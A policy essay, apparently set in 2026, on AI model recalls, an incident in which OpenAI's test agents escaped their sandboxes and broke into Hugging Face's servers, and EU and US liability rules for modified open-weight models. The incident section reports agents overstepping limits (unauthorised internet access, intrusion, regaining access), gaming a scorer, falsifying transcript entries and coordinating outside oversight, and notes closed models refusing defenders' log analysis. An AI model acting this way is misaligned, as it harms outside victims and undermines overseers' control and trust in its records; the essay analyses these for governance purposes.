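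A developer and an ordinary customer can settle by contract what a model may be used for. The developer may refuse to sell for some purposes, and the customer may go elsewhere. The department was already going elsewhere, and a government lawyer said in July that it would finish replacing Anthropic's products by 30 September, according to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic Wins Court Challenge To US Supply-Chain Risk Label*. But the US government, as the state, can also keep a supplier out of other companies' defence work, which gives its demands a force that no ordinary customer's would have.

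A developer's contract is weak protection for the public. Anthropic's ban on mass surveillance bound the department only while it used Claude, and Hegseth had said that other suppliers didn't object. The department could also run an open-weight model and remove its refusals, and then no supplier could set limits. If Americans want a firm limit on AI surveillance by their own government, they would need legislation.

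### Depending on a company and its government

The June order shows how useful being able to recall a model could be in an emergency. If Fable 5 had been giving attackers serious help, Anthropic could have stopped it within hours. xAI took 11 days to place its first limit on Grok's image editing, and a developer could never impose a limit on copies of a model that people had already downloaded. The power to recall a model helps only until an open-weight model catches up, though, and Z.ai published GLM-5.3 just two months after the order to Anthropic ended.

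The same speed makes a mistaken recall harmful. Anthropic says it had deployed the model to hundreds of millions of people. They lost access without warning, a published reason or a chance to object, and Anthropic apologised to them even though it had opposed the order.

Secrecy is reasonable at first, because publishing the details of a bypass helps attackers. That reason weakens once the danger has passed, and the government could at least have published the standard it applied. Just Security warned that without broader safety rules, the Commerce Department might have to keep issuing private, one-off orders. Anthropic did not dispute the government's power. It wants the government to be able to block unsafe models through a transparent process set out in law.

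Customers can only partly prepare for another recall. Greenberg Traurig advised companies to find every program that sends requests to the restricted models, including programs that switch automatically to a developer's newest version. A business may not know it depends on Fable 5 until something stops working.

Customers abroad have less say, since the order came from a government they don't elect. Some European lawmakers called the US government's power over the models a "kill switch" and said it was a reason for the EU to secure its own AI. An open-weight model on a European server would keep running after such an order, so a hospital could keep one as a backup. But the hospital would have to test and secure the model itself, and the backup might be less capable than the closed model.

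## The Hugging Face break-in: a closed developer loses control of its agents

OpenAI had as much control over one of its unreleased models as Anthropic had over Fable 5. In July 2026, AI agents built on that model broke into the systems that run Hugging Face's live service. Nine days after the break-in began, and four days after Hugging Face announced it, OpenAI realised that its agents were responsible.

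### From a missing file to a break-in

OpenAI was measuring how well its models could hack. In its test, ExploitGym, an agent receives a program with a known flaw and must use that flaw to retrieve a hidden string, or flag. The agents worked in sandboxes (isolated virtual computers) and should have had no contact with the internet or one another. OpenAI had switched off the filters it uses on its public products because it wanted to see the models' full ability.

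The trouble had started two months earlier. According to OpenAI's technical report on the incident, an agent in a training run on 12 May needed a file it couldn't get, so it left a note for other agents in a shared internal service. Other agents found such notes and added their own, using the service as an unofficial message board. By 26 May, agents were also reaching the internet without permission, and around that time an OpenAI team noticed both problems. On 27 June, a security alert led staff to an ExploitGym run, but the people on call advised that the run could continue.

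In early July, the agents' traffic crashed the service. OpenAI rebuilt it, which wiped the message board, and restarted the hacking tests on 7 July. The leaders handling the repair did not know the board was significant. On 8 July, agents reached the internet again and set up a new board.

Two days later, an agent found 14 working Hugging Face credentials in a public dataset and shared them. On 11 July, agents combined credentials like these with previously unknown flaws in Hugging Face's software and began running commands on its servers. In under 13 hours, they went from controlling one small part of the system to having administrator-level access across several groups of machines. They ran code on 41 server processes and downloaded four private code repositories and some private data. Hugging Face counted about 17,600 recovered actions between 9 and 13 July (quoted in Schneier on Security,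 *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face*, 2026). Most of them failed (Forlini, *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets*, 2026).

### How the victim found its attacker

According to noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion*, Hugging Face's monitoring software flagged the intrusion, but the alerts were given too low a priority, so nobody saw the full extent of the attack while it was under way. The company locked the agents out on 13 July. By then the attack had weakened, because many of the agents, including the most important coordinators, had stopped early on 12 July for reasons outside investigators could not establish.

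| Date | Hugging Face | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| 11–13 July | Agents break in; the company locks them out | Does not know |
| 16 July | Announces an intrusion by an unidentified AI system | Learns of the intrusion |
| 17 July | – | Asks, as a customer, whether the intrusion affected its data |
| 19 July | – | Gets an alert about unusual activity in its own systems |
| 20 July | Confirms that the two investigations overlap | Links its agents to the break-in and begins containment |
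| 21 July | – | Announces that its models were responsible |
| 27 July | Publishes a detailed timeline | – |
| 26 August | – | Publishes its technical report, alongside an independent one |

The two companies made the connection partly by luck. OpenAI found Hugging Face credentials among files its agents had stored elsewhere and asked Hugging Face to cancel them. According to Willison's *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (2026), OpenAI understood what had happened when Hugging Face replied that it had already cancelled them. Hugging Face had also found the name of an OpenAI server in its own evidence.

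Before that call, Hugging Face could describe what the attacker had done but could not identify it. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) considered two possibilities, a hosted model with its safeguards bypassed or an unrestricted open-weight model. The attacker was running on closed models inside the company that developed them, which had turned off the safeguards itself. Clem Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, thought his company had caught the attack before the humans behind it got involved, but no human had ordered it.

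### Why the agents attacked

Two staff members of METR and one of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, wrote the independent report, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026). It found that roughly 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on the main message board. About 700 of them joined the attack. Around 95% of the agents involved ran on the unreleased model and the rest on GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI sells to the public.

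The agents were trying to cheat on their test. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks, and some of these were probably impossible. Of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board, 93% came from this group. An unsolved task was therefore more than 40 times as likely to come up there as any other task:

$$\frac{0.93/198}{0.07/700} \approx 47$$

Within four hours, agents had worked out how to calculate the flag for any task, according to Greenblatt's (2026) summary of the findings, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. They didn't think this would be enough, because they had read the ExploitGym paper and concluded that an automatic scorer would check how they had obtained the flag. OpenAI's version of the test made no such check, so the agents could have passed by submitting the flags they had calculated, and the attack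 on Hugging Face gained them nothing.

OpenAI stresses that the agents were searching for solutions to their tasks, but Wijk and colleagues think they mainly wanted to learn how the scorer worked so that they could fool it. The second explanation fits better with the fact that many agents already had their flags. Its weakness is that the investigators left most of the reading of about 1,300 very long transcripts to GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models in the attack. They caught it making errors and could not rule out that it had misled them on purpose.

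Many agents recognised that the attack was outside their task and joined anyway. Over 90% of the 533 agents that had already spent several hours on the board took part, some perhaps only briefly. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes one agent that hesitated to run unauthorised code on Hugging Face's systems. Another agent then posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline, and the hesitant agent treated this as authorisation. A few agents refused to take part, and one called the activity clearly unethical.

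Wijk and colleagues also found false entries in about 7% of the transcripts, where an agent appeared to run one command but had run another. These were all small and obvious tests, and the agents' stated aim was to deceive the scorer, not human readers. But investigators rely on the same records, so more skilful falsification could make a later incident much harder to reconstruct.

OpenAI traces the behaviour partly to training. It had trained the unreleased model to be persistent and to work with other agents. During training, agents sometimes earned rewards for breaking out of a task's limits, which made them more likely to do it again, much as GPT-4o had learned to flatter from users' ratings. After the incident, OpenAI searched old training records and found that both this kind of cheating and the more serious kinds of unauthorised communication had become more common as training went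 on.

### A model only its developer could examine

A closed developer's usual safeguards, such as account checks and filters on its public service, protect the public from misuse by its customers. They do little to control a model that the developer's own staff are testing with those filters off. OpenAI never meant to release the model and let only a small number of employees use it, but these limits did not prevent the break-in either.

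In the gpt-oss case, OpenAI tested a model for danger before deciding whether to publish it, but in this case the testing itself caused the danger. After the incident, OpenAI measured how often its models attacked outside infrastructure during ExploitGym. It found that the rate could fall more than a hundredfold when it used the instructions and surrounding software of its public ChatGPT service. If the company's preliminary result holds, the same model can be much more dangerous in a developer's laboratory than in its public product.

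Outsiders could learn about the model only through OpenAI. Wijk and colleagues spent six days at the company over three visits. OpenAI set the dates they could investigate and could remove any non-public information from their report. It let them quote at most 30 passages of the agents' reasoning. The agreement excluded how the behaviour had arisen in training, how well OpenAI's safeguards worked and how the company had handled the incident.

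The investigators could not run the main model because OpenAI had encrypted it and blocked access to it. This was a sensible way to contain it, but it ruled out testing whether the model would do the same again, or something worse.

OpenAI was fairly generous within those limits. It invited the team back twice to fill gaps in the data, gave it more than a thousand unredacted transcripts and let staff answer questions. The team took no payment but used about $400,000 in free computing credits. The team says OpenAI removed nothing important to the report's conclusions, apart from what the report notes.

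Wijk and colleagues also admit that they knew while drafting that a harsh report might discourage other companies from inviting investigators. They stand by their conclusions, but any investigator who needs an invitation has this problem. A commenter on the LessWrong post *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning* called OpenAI's terms extremely restrictive. The commenter wanted investigators to have access like that of the NTSB, the US agency that investigates transport accidents, and suggested legislation to require such access after sufficiently serious incidents.

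METR says a thorough investigation would need the ability to run every model involved, complete transcripts, interviews with staff and searches of the training data, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*. The earlier audit experiment at Anthropic supports at least the need to search the training data, since the teams that found the planted aim had that data as well as the weights. For the Hugging Face incident, Wijk and colleagues had most of the transcripts and some of the interviews, but neither the main model nor its training data.

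### Stopping the model, and the chances to do it sooner

Once OpenAI understood what had happened, it could act on every copy of the model. On 20 July it blocked ExploitGym from running and reduced its research systems' internet access. By 23 July it reported that it had shut down all work with that family of models and locked the weights. On 25 July it stopped all training and use of the main model. It found and shut down another saved version on 29 July, which shows that even a developer with sole control can briefly lose track of a copy.

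OpenAI then also paused reinforcement learning, the stage of training that rewards successful behaviour, on its latest models intended for release. It began requiring automatic monitoring of the written reasoning of models at or above GPT-5.6 Sol's level whenever they use tools in this kind of training or in tests. Staff who receive a severe alert should pause the work if they cannot show within 30 minutes that the alert is false. On 26 August, some research was slowly resuming under these rules, but OpenAI's largest planned training run was still on hold. The company released GPT-6 Astra in September.

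OpenAI had held all these powers since May but had not used them despite several warnings. Its existing monitors were not running on these tests. OpenAI says its current monitoring would have alerted staff more than a day before the break-in. That estimate is probably somewhat optimistic, because the company improved the monitors after learning what to look for.

The delay also hurt OpenAI. Between 13 and 19 July, agents turned back to OpenAI's network and gained full administrator control of a research cluster. On 19 July, agents running on a different unreleased model found material the earlier agents had left behind and used it to regain access to the shared service. The alert that finally exposed the break-in was about activity inside OpenAI, not the attack on Hugging Face.

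Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) reports that AI companies can no longer guarantee that agents will stay inside their test environments, and that researchers expect similar incidents as agents improve, even with stronger controls. OpenAI is also changing its training to give agents credit for recognising an impossible task and stopping. This addresses the cause more directly than stronger controls do, but the agents' interest in fooling scorers suggests that some may learn only to look as if they had stopped.

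OpenAI admitted responsibility for the incident, published its findings and wrote that the break-in should never have happened. Hugging Face had reported the intrusion to law enforcement before anyone knew where it came from. The FBI declined to comment to Fortune in late July.

### The defenders whom closed models refused

After the attack, Hugging Face needed to analyse more than 17,000 recorded events, and first tried using leading closed models through their commercial interfaces. This meant sending the models real attack commands and malicious code. The providers' safeguards blocked the requests because they could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker. Forlini identifies the models as Anthropic's Opus and Fable, which refused a large part of the work.

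Hugging Face switched to GLM-5.2, the open-weight model that had matched closed hacking models from four months earlier, and ran a compressed version on its own machines. The company says using AI for the analysis let it finish in hours what would usually take days. Because the model ran locally, the analysis did not send the stolen credentials in the records outside the company's systems.

In an interview for *Hugging Face says it resorted to a Chinese AI model* (Forlini, 2026), Delangue concluded from this that open-source models are the fastest way to give all defenders the abilities that attackers have. He said a company under attack needs tools that won't refuse to examine malicious code or get its account flagged. His company's business depends on open models, but it had also just had this problem itself.

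The incident is good evidence that a company under attack benefits from having a capable model that no provider can withhold. It doesn't show that GLM-5.2 stopped the attack. Forlini's article and Sherman's analysis, *What the OpenAI-Hugging Face incident reveals about US-China AI interdependence* (2026), both credit the model with helping to detect the intrusion. Hugging Face's account credits it only with the later analysis and does not name the model its detection system used.

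Hugging Face is also an unusual victim because it has AI specialists and powerful processors, and could set up a very large model at short notice. A reader of its disclosure asked whether a much smaller model would be good enough for companies without such equipment, but one case isn't enough to tell. A hospital with a small IT team would probably need an outside security firm to run the model.

Closed developers could solve part of the problem by vetting defenders in advance and relaxing the safeguards for those they trust. When Wijk and colleagues tried to analyse the attack with GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI's filters interfered until the company gave them a version without the hacking filters. They called this version crucial to their work.

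Vetted access has weaknesses, however. A company needs approval before an attack, because an attack can unfold over a weekend, as the main part of this one did. The developer would have to keep out criminals posing as investigators without turning away small organisations that lack credentials. A government order could also cut off approved users, as the June order did to Anthropic's customers. And the defender still has to send its evidence to another company. If Hugging Face had used an OpenAI model, it would have been sending OpenAI evidence about OpenAI's own agents. That might have revealed the connection sooner, but it would also have let OpenAI see the investigation before Hugging Face knew whose agents they were.

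Hugging Face said its experience was not an argument against closed developers' safeguards. It advised defenders to choose and test a model they can run themselves before they need it. SANS Internet Storm Center's *When the "Autonomous Attacker" Is Your Own AI Model* similarly warns defenders not to assume that their tools will work on real attack material.

David Sacks, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, went further and argued that there was no reason to limit American models on tasks that Chinese models perform without difficulty. This marginal-risk argument is reasonable for analysing records of an attack, which GLM-5.2 evidently could do, but it is much weaker for tasks where the best closed models are well ahead.

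Sherman concludes more modestly that policymakers should test which models help defenders in practice, because a US ban on Chinese models would have deprived Hugging Face of the tool it ended up using. He accepts that Chinese models could contain backdoors. Hugging Face kept its data from Z.ai by running GLM-5.2 on its own machines, but that alone could not show that the model's analysis was sound.

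### Would anyone notice open-weight agents doing this?

Other developers' models also cheat on hacking tests. The UK AI Security Institute found that all five leading models it examined tried to cheat, in 8% to 14% of runs, according to *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face*, an article from DeepLearning.AI. The institute considers these figures a minimum. In about half of the runs where GPT-5.6 Sol cheated, it attacked a system other than its target. Wijk and colleagues add that improvised message boards have appeared in incidents involving other companies' agents.

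OpenAI expects many other models, including open ones, to reach comparable abilities soon. Whether they behave the same way will depend on their training. In Irregular's tests, though, GLM-5.3 repeatedly broke the rules to get correct answers, which suggests that cheating isn't limited to closed models. Suppose a university laboratory gives several hundred open-weight agents a set of hacking tasks, some of them impossible, and the agents get out and break into a hospital.

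The hospital would have about the same chance of noticing as Hugging Face did, since it would rely on its own monitoring. Finding the source would be harder, because Z.ai would have no records of what a downloaded model did. Investigators would depend on the laboratory, which might have kept no logs and might have no one watching for alerts. OpenAI had a security team and monitoring software, and still took 11 days to notice after its agents reached the internet. A laboratory that did notice could decide to say nothing, and investigators might then assume a criminal had launched the attack.

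If the laboratory did come forward, open weights would let researchers anywhere download the same model, give it the same tasks and see whether it attacked again. Nobody outside OpenAI can do this with the model that broke into Hugging Face. Researchers would still need the laboratory's transcripts to find out what the agents had done.

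## The EU AI Act and US state laws: who answers for a modified model

OpenAI admitted responsibility for the Hugging Face break-in after it happened, but the EU's AI Act assigns responsibility for general-purpose models in advance, mostly to the *provider*. Article 3 defines a provider as anyone who develops a model, or has one developed, and places it on the EU market under their own name, even for free. OpenAI is therefore the provider of gpt-oss, and Z.ai, although a Chinese company, is the provider of GLM-5.3. Someone who retrains one of these models usually does not become its provider, even if the retrained model no longer refuses any request.

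### What a provider owes

The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) explain which models the rules cover. A model probably counts as general-purpose if its training took more than 10^23 operations (single calculations) and it can produce language, or turn text into images or video. The Commission bases its enforcement on the guidelines, but they do not bind providers, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the Act means.

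Under Article 51, a model is presumed to have *systemic risk* if its training took more than 10^25 operations. Systemic risk is the risk of large-scale harm to health, safety or society from the most advanced models. The Commission can also designate a model that took less training. Articles 53 and 54 apply to general-purpose models with or without systemic risk, and Article 55 applies only to those with it.

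| Duty | Provision | Does open-source release remove it? | Can the developer meet it once the weights are public? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep technical documentation for the authorities | 53(1)(a) | Yes, unless the model has systemic risk | Yes |
| Inform businesses that build on the model | 53(1)(b) | Yes, unless the model has systemic risk | Yes |
| Have a policy for obeying copyright law | 53(1)(c) | No | Only for its own later training |
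| Publish a summary of the training content | 53(1)(d) | No | Yes |
| Appoint an EU representative, if based elsewhere | 54 | Yes, unless the model has systemic risk | Yes |
| Evaluate the model, including by attacking it | 55(1)(a) | No | Yes, but not every altered copy |
| Assess and reduce systemic risks | 55(1)(b) | No | It can assess them, but cannot change existing copies |
| Track and report serious incidents | 55(1)(c) | No | Only incidents it learns about |
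| Protect the model and its hardware | 55(1)(d) | No | Protecting the published weights from theft no longer helps |

The exemption rewards transparency, because a developer that publishes the weights, the design and instructions for use has already given other businesses much of what the paperwork would contain. The two duties about copyright and training content remain because these materials don't show what the model was trained on.

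The exemption does not cover models with systemic risk. Publishing such a model's weights lets outsiders examine it but does not limit what people do with it. The Commission also does not accept a provider's safeguards as a reason to classify a model as less risky. That rule suits open-weight models because people can remove their safeguards.

Only some open-weight models qualify for the exemption, because the licence must let anyone obtain, use, alter and redistribute the model without paying. The MIT licence on GLM-5.3 and the Apache 2.0 licence on gpt-oss meet this requirement. Meta's Llama licence does not, because companies with more than 700 million monthly users need separate permission. The guidelines allow a developer to verify who downloads a model and to forbid some dangerous uses. However, everyone who passes the check must be free to pass the model on, so verification would slow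 the model's spread more than control it.

### What the Commission has enforced

These duties began on 2 August 2025, but the Commission could enforce them only from 2 August 2026. Models already on the market when the duties began, such as the first DeepSeek R1, have until August 2027 to comply. OpenAI released gpt-oss three days after the duties began, so it does not get this extra time.

The Commission can now demand information (Article 91), test a model (Article 92), require changes or a recall (Article 93), and fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher (Article 101). Its first demands for information probably went out on 24 August, the date Mätzler gives in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. He is likely to know because he is a lawyer whose firm represents providers. Mondaq's *The European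 Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives 29 August, the day a commissioner confirmed the demands.

One set of requests covered safety, outside testing and monitoring after release. The other went to more than 30 companies that had not published summaries of their training content. Arab 48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026) reports that Chinese companies also received requests, but the Commission has not named the recipients. Receiving a request does not mean that a company broke the law.

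In October the Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic about the agents that had broken into other organisations' systems. On 4 December, Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* reported that the Commission planned to open formal proceedings against both companies that month or in January. A Commission spokesperson confirmed only the requests for information.

Such a case would test whether the Act covers a model that its developer never released. Article 3 excludes models used for research and development before they reach the market. Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* quotes a Commission official who accepts that this exclusion applies during testing, but argues that the Act applies once a model escapes and affects the EU market. The companies may well challenge this broad reading in court. The Commission has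 a stronger case over GPT-5.6 Sol, which ran some of the agents and was already on sale.

This dispute doesn't arise with open weights, because uploading a model for download in the EU counts as placing it on the market. But a recall order would reach only Z.ai's own files. The EU's voluntary code of practice, which helps providers show that they comply, takes part of this problem into account. According to *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025), the code acknowledges that misuse of open-weight models is hard to monitor, and steers their developers towards safeguards before release, clear documentation and warnings to users.

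### When a modifier becomes a provider

The AI Act does not specify when someone who alters another company's model becomes a provider. Under the Commission's guidelines, this happens only if the change significantly affects the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The indicator is the amount of computing, and a modifier becomes a provider if the modification takes more than a third of the computing used to train the original.

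For a model trained with 10^25 operations, the threshold is about 3.3 × 10^24. Suppose a modifier spends 2,200 GPU-hours (hours of work by one graphics processor) on retraining the model to stop refusing, and each processor does 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second:

$$2{,}200 \times 3{,}600 \times 4 \times 10^{14} \approx 3.2 \times 10^{21}$$

This is about a thousandth of the threshold. At the same speed, the modifier would need about 2.3 million GPU-hours to reach it, slightly more than OpenAI used to train gpt-oss-120b from scratch.

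The Commission used a proportion because training on the same examples takes more computing for a larger model, so a fixed threshold would treat modifiers of large and small models differently. But the amount of computing doesn't show how training changed the model. The insecure-code experiments needed only 6,000 examples, and removing refusals also takes little computing. Someone who removes refusals may well change the model's systemic risk, which is the Commission's own test, and still fall far below its indicator.

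If modifiers cannot find out or estimate how much computing the original model took, the threshold is a third of 10^25 floating-point operations for a model with systemic risk and a third of 10^23, or about 23,000 GPU-hours, for any other. A business could therefore become a provider with a hundredth of the computing because the original developer kept poor records. This is most likely with exempt open-source models, whose developers do not have to draw up the technical documentation.

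A modifier who crosses the threshold has to document only the modification and the data used for it. But if the original model had systemic risk, the modifier takes on all the duties in Article 55 and must notify the Commission. The Commission says that few modifications currently cross the threshold and that it set the rule with future ones in mind.

The guidelines justify the threshold partly on the grounds that a developer cannot reasonably foresee how such a large modification will change the risk. This implies that developers should foresee the effects of smaller modifications. A provider of an open-weight model with systemic risk would then have to consider what happens when someone removes its refusals, as OpenAI considered before releasing gpt-oss. This division of labour is sensible because the developer can run the test once, before thousands of people have the weights.

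It works only for models with systemic risk. At the speed assumed above, the 2.1 million hours that OpenAI reported for gpt-oss-120b come to about 3 × 10^24 operations, less than a third of the 10^25 threshold. The true total may be higher, since developers must also count the computing they use to generate unpublished training data. But if the rough estimate is right and the Commission doesn't designate the model, the Act did not require OpenAI's hostile fine-tuning test. It also would not require one from a person who retrained gpt-oss and posted the result.

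The responsible party may be different when a customer fine-tunes a model through a closed developer's service. The guidelines suggest that control over the weights can decide who counts as the modifier. OpenAI keeps the weights of every customer's version of GPT-4o, so it might remain the provider of all of them.

### Finished products and criminal law

Someone who modifies a model and has no obligations for the model itself may still have obligations for a product built on it. The AI Act has separate rules for *AI systems*, such as a chatbot or a program that sorts patients, and these rules do not depend on how much computing power anyone used to train or modify the model.

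Suppose a software supplier fine-tunes Alibaba's Qwen to decide which emergency patients a hospital sees first. The Act lists emergency triage as a high-risk use, so the supplier will have to manage the risks, keep records, test for accuracy and let staff overrule the program. The supplier can do all this with an open-weight model because it controls its own product. But Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026) reports that legislators postponed the high-risk rules to 2 December 2027, and to 2 August 2028 for systems built into regulated products. Until then, patients have to rely on older laws, such as those on medical devices.

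Some of the Act's rules on AI systems already apply. A business must tell people when they are dealing with a chatbot, unless this is obvious. The Act also bans certain systems, including, since 2 December, those that make intimate images of people without their consent. These rules also cover open-source systems. National authorities enforce most of them, while the AI Office handles products whose maker also developed the underlying model.

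The supplier can also complain to the European Commission if Alibaba breaks its duties. The Commission's *Complaints channel for downstream providers using general-purpose AI models* (2026) is open to businesses that build systems on another provider's model. It could help the supplier get missing documentation, if Alibaba owed any, but it was not designed for patients harmed by the finished product.

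Criminal law covers people who misuse a model, whether it is open-weight or closed. A 2013 EU directive on attacks against information systems requires member states to punish people who break into computers. It also requires them to punish anyone who distributes a program designed or adapted primarily for such attacks, intending it to be used for them. A modifier who trained a model for extortion and advertised it to criminals could be guilty of this second offence. It would be much harder to convict someone who had only removed a model's refusals, because the modified model can also write letters, explain chemistry and help a hospital check its own defences. Prosecutors would also have to identify the modifier, and many people post models under pseudonyms.

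### Compensation for injuries

Victims may care more about compensation than about fines. The EU's Product Liability Directive, 2024/2853, counts software as a product and applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. An injured person must prove that the product was defective and caused the harm, but not that its maker was careless. A court can order the maker to disclose evidence and presume a defect if the maker refuses.

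This directive treats modifiers more strictly than the Commission's guidelines do. Anyone who substantially modifies a product outside the original maker's control and then supplies it counts as its manufacturer, however little computing power the modification took. If the hospital's supplier introduced a fault while fine-tuning Qwen and a patient died as a result, the supplier could be liable even if the fine-tuning took only a few hours.

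The directive exempts free and open-source software developed or supplied outside a commercial activity. A student who posts a retrained model for free would normally not be liable. If a company builds that model into a product and sells it, an injured patient can claim from the company but not from the student. This puts the cost on a business that chose the model, could have tested it and can buy insurance.

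It is less clear whether a large company that gives its weights away is acting outside a commercial activity. Alibaba charges nothing for many Qwen models but sells computing services on which customers run them. The directive treats software as commercial when its maker supplies it for a price, or for personal data that the maker uses for more than improving the software's security or compatibility. Courts will probably have to decide whether a free download from a company that profits in other ways also counts as commercial.

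The directive also covers only individuals, and only for death, injury, damage to property or loss of data. It excludes property and data used only for work. Hugging Face could not have used it to claim against OpenAI for the break-in. If someone had digitally undressed a woman in a photo, she could claim for a medically recognised psychological injury, but not for humiliation alone. To claim, she would also need to know which website had made the picture.

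### California, New York and Illinois

US state laws focus on the largest developers. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, covers models trained with more than 10^26 operations, ten times the EU's threshold for systemic risk. That total includes the computing used for fine-tuning and other changes that a developer makes to an earlier model. But the law counts people as developers only if they have used, or intend to use, that much computing themselves, so the modifier who used 2,200 GPU-hours has no obligations under it.

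SB 53 requires a developer to publish a report when it releases a new model. Companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue must also publish a framework for handling catastrophic risks. The framework must describe how the company secures its *unreleased* weights, which shows that the drafters considered open release. Developers must report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger.

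New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Legislators amended it to resemble SB 53, but it gives companies only 72 hours to report an incident. The amendments also removed a clause, in the version legislators first passed, that would have forbidden developers to release a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. That was the most important clause for open weights, because developers can't prevent copies from spreading after release.

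Illinois's SB 315 adds an annual outside audit. 虎嗅网's *欧盟首次对通用人工智能模型发出信息请求函，聚焦系统性风险* (2026), a Chinese legal commentary, notes that the law expressly covers a model's development as well as its release. However, the main disclosure duties still begin at release. An auditor present during training could have asked OpenAI about its agents' message board in May, two months before the break-in.

| Law | Distinctive duty | Can the developer meet it once the weights are public? |
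|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Publish safety documents and report incidents within 15 days | Yes for the documents, but only for incidents it learns about |
| New York's RAISE Act | Report incidents within 72 hours | Only for incidents it learns about |
| Illinois's SB 315 | Undergo an annual outside audit | Yes for its own conduct, but the auditor cannot inspect private copies |
| California's SB 1047 (vetoed) | Be able to shut the model down | Only for copies it controls |

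SB 1047, which California's governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in September 2024, was much more demanding. Before training a covered model, a developer would have needed the ability to shut it down completely. Supporters of open weights objected that nobody could do this for downloaded copies. The legislature responded by limiting the duty to models under the developer's control. The duty would therefore not have applied to downloaded copies, and OpenAI could have complied and still published gpt-oss.

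The bill also had a threshold for modifiers, like the EU's but set at a fixed amount. Anyone who spent more than $10 million fine-tuning a covered model with at least 3 × 10^25 operations would have become responsible for the result. Below that threshold, the original developer would have had to take reasonable care that modified versions did not cause critical harm. This would have closed much of the gap in the EU's guidelines, but it would have made open release much riskier for developers, who could have been sued over a stranger's changes. SB 53 dropped the idea. Developers' duties in the US may still change, because some federal proposals would override state laws like these.

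### Models that many parties train together

All these laws assume that an identifiable organisation trained the model. Some groups now train models over the internet on computers owned by many different people. Usually, each participant trains a full copy of the model on a share of the data, and the software regularly combines their changes into a new shared version.

Prime Intellect, an American company, finished training INTELLECT-1 this way in November 2024, using computers from 30 contributors on three continents. Nous Research, another American company, began a larger training run called Consilience in May 2025. The technical report for Covenant-72B, published in March 2026, describes a run that anyone could join without approval. Training takes roughly six operations per weight for each token of training text, by a common rule of thumb.

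| Model | Weights | Training tokens | Approximate operations |
|---|---|---|---|
| INTELLECT-1 | 10 billion | 1 trillion | 6 × 10^22 |
| Covenant-72B | 72 billion | 1.1 trillion | 5 × 10^23 |
| Consilience | 40 billion | 20 trillion planned | 5 × 10^24 if completed |

INTELLECT-1 is below even the EU's indicator for a general-purpose model. The other two are above it, but neither would reach the systemic-risk threshold. Prime Intellect's later INTELLECT-3 has 106 billion weights, but the company made it by further training a Z.ai model on a single cluster of processors, so we can infer little about joint training from its size.

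When a consortium places a model on the market, the Commission expects the coordinator to be the provider in most cases. In others, the provider might be the consortium itself, and the Commission would decide case by case. Prime Intellect would clearly be the provider of INTELLECT-1, because it wrote the software, organised the contributors and published the model under its own name. The people who lent it processors would probably have no obligations under the Act. A network with anonymous members and no company behind it would be much harder to regulate, because the Commission would have no identifiable person or company to fine or ask for information.

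A coordinator willing to comply could meet most of the paperwork duties, and could notify the Commission before training began if it expected the training to exceed 10^25 operations. It would have more trouble with safety tests, because when every participant holds a full copy of the model during training, any of them can save it. By the time the coordinator tested the finished model and found it too dangerous to publish, participants could already have copies that were nearly as capable.

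## The American dispute over open weights in 2026

The EU and several US states had rules for the largest models by 2026, but the US federal government was still arguing over whether to restrict open-weight models at all. The dispute became urgent in July because of Kimi K3, which Moonshot AI announced on the 16th. Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* reports that the model came close to the leading US models at a fraction of the cost.

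On 24 July, Uren (2026) wrote in *Knives Are Out for Open-Weight AI Models* that the Trump administration seemed certain to add some Chinese technology companies to the Entity List, which restricts American exports to the organisations on it. Beijing was apparently considering its own export limits, which could cover Chinese open-weight models.

### The open letter and Anthropic's reply

The same day, 25 companies, investors and associations published Nvidia's open letter *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026). The first signatories included Microsoft, Meta, IBM, Hugging Face and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz. Google and OpenAI signed that weekend, but Anthropic did not.

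The letter's first argument is economic. A hospital or a start-up can build on an open-weight model without training its own or paying top prices for simple tasks. Many companies can adapt and sell the same model, and competition between them lowers prices. Customers also keep control of their data and don't depend on one supplier.

Its other arguments are about safety. If attackers use advanced AI, defenders need models of comparable ability to detect and simulate attacks. Closed models can also be breached or fail in ways outsiders can't detect, and a country that relies on a few of them has a few single points of failure. (The letter doesn't mention the June order that disabled two Claude models for every customer, but that was a recent example of such dependence.)

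The signatories concede that a developer loses control of weights after releasing them, and that modified versions are hard to trace or reverse. They still oppose a ban and want protections tied to "real and demonstrated harms". That standard is sensible for a product the maker can withdraw, but once an open-weight model has been shown to cause harm, it may be too late for protections to help.

On 27 July, Anthropic published a reply by its chief executive, Dario Amodei. He wrote that the company had never advocated a ban and called open-weight models without dangerous capabilities a public good. His main fear is that an authoritarian government will build more powerful models than the US has and use them for military dominance or repression. That could happen whether or not the government publishes its weights, and the most dangerous model might be one it trains in secret for its army.

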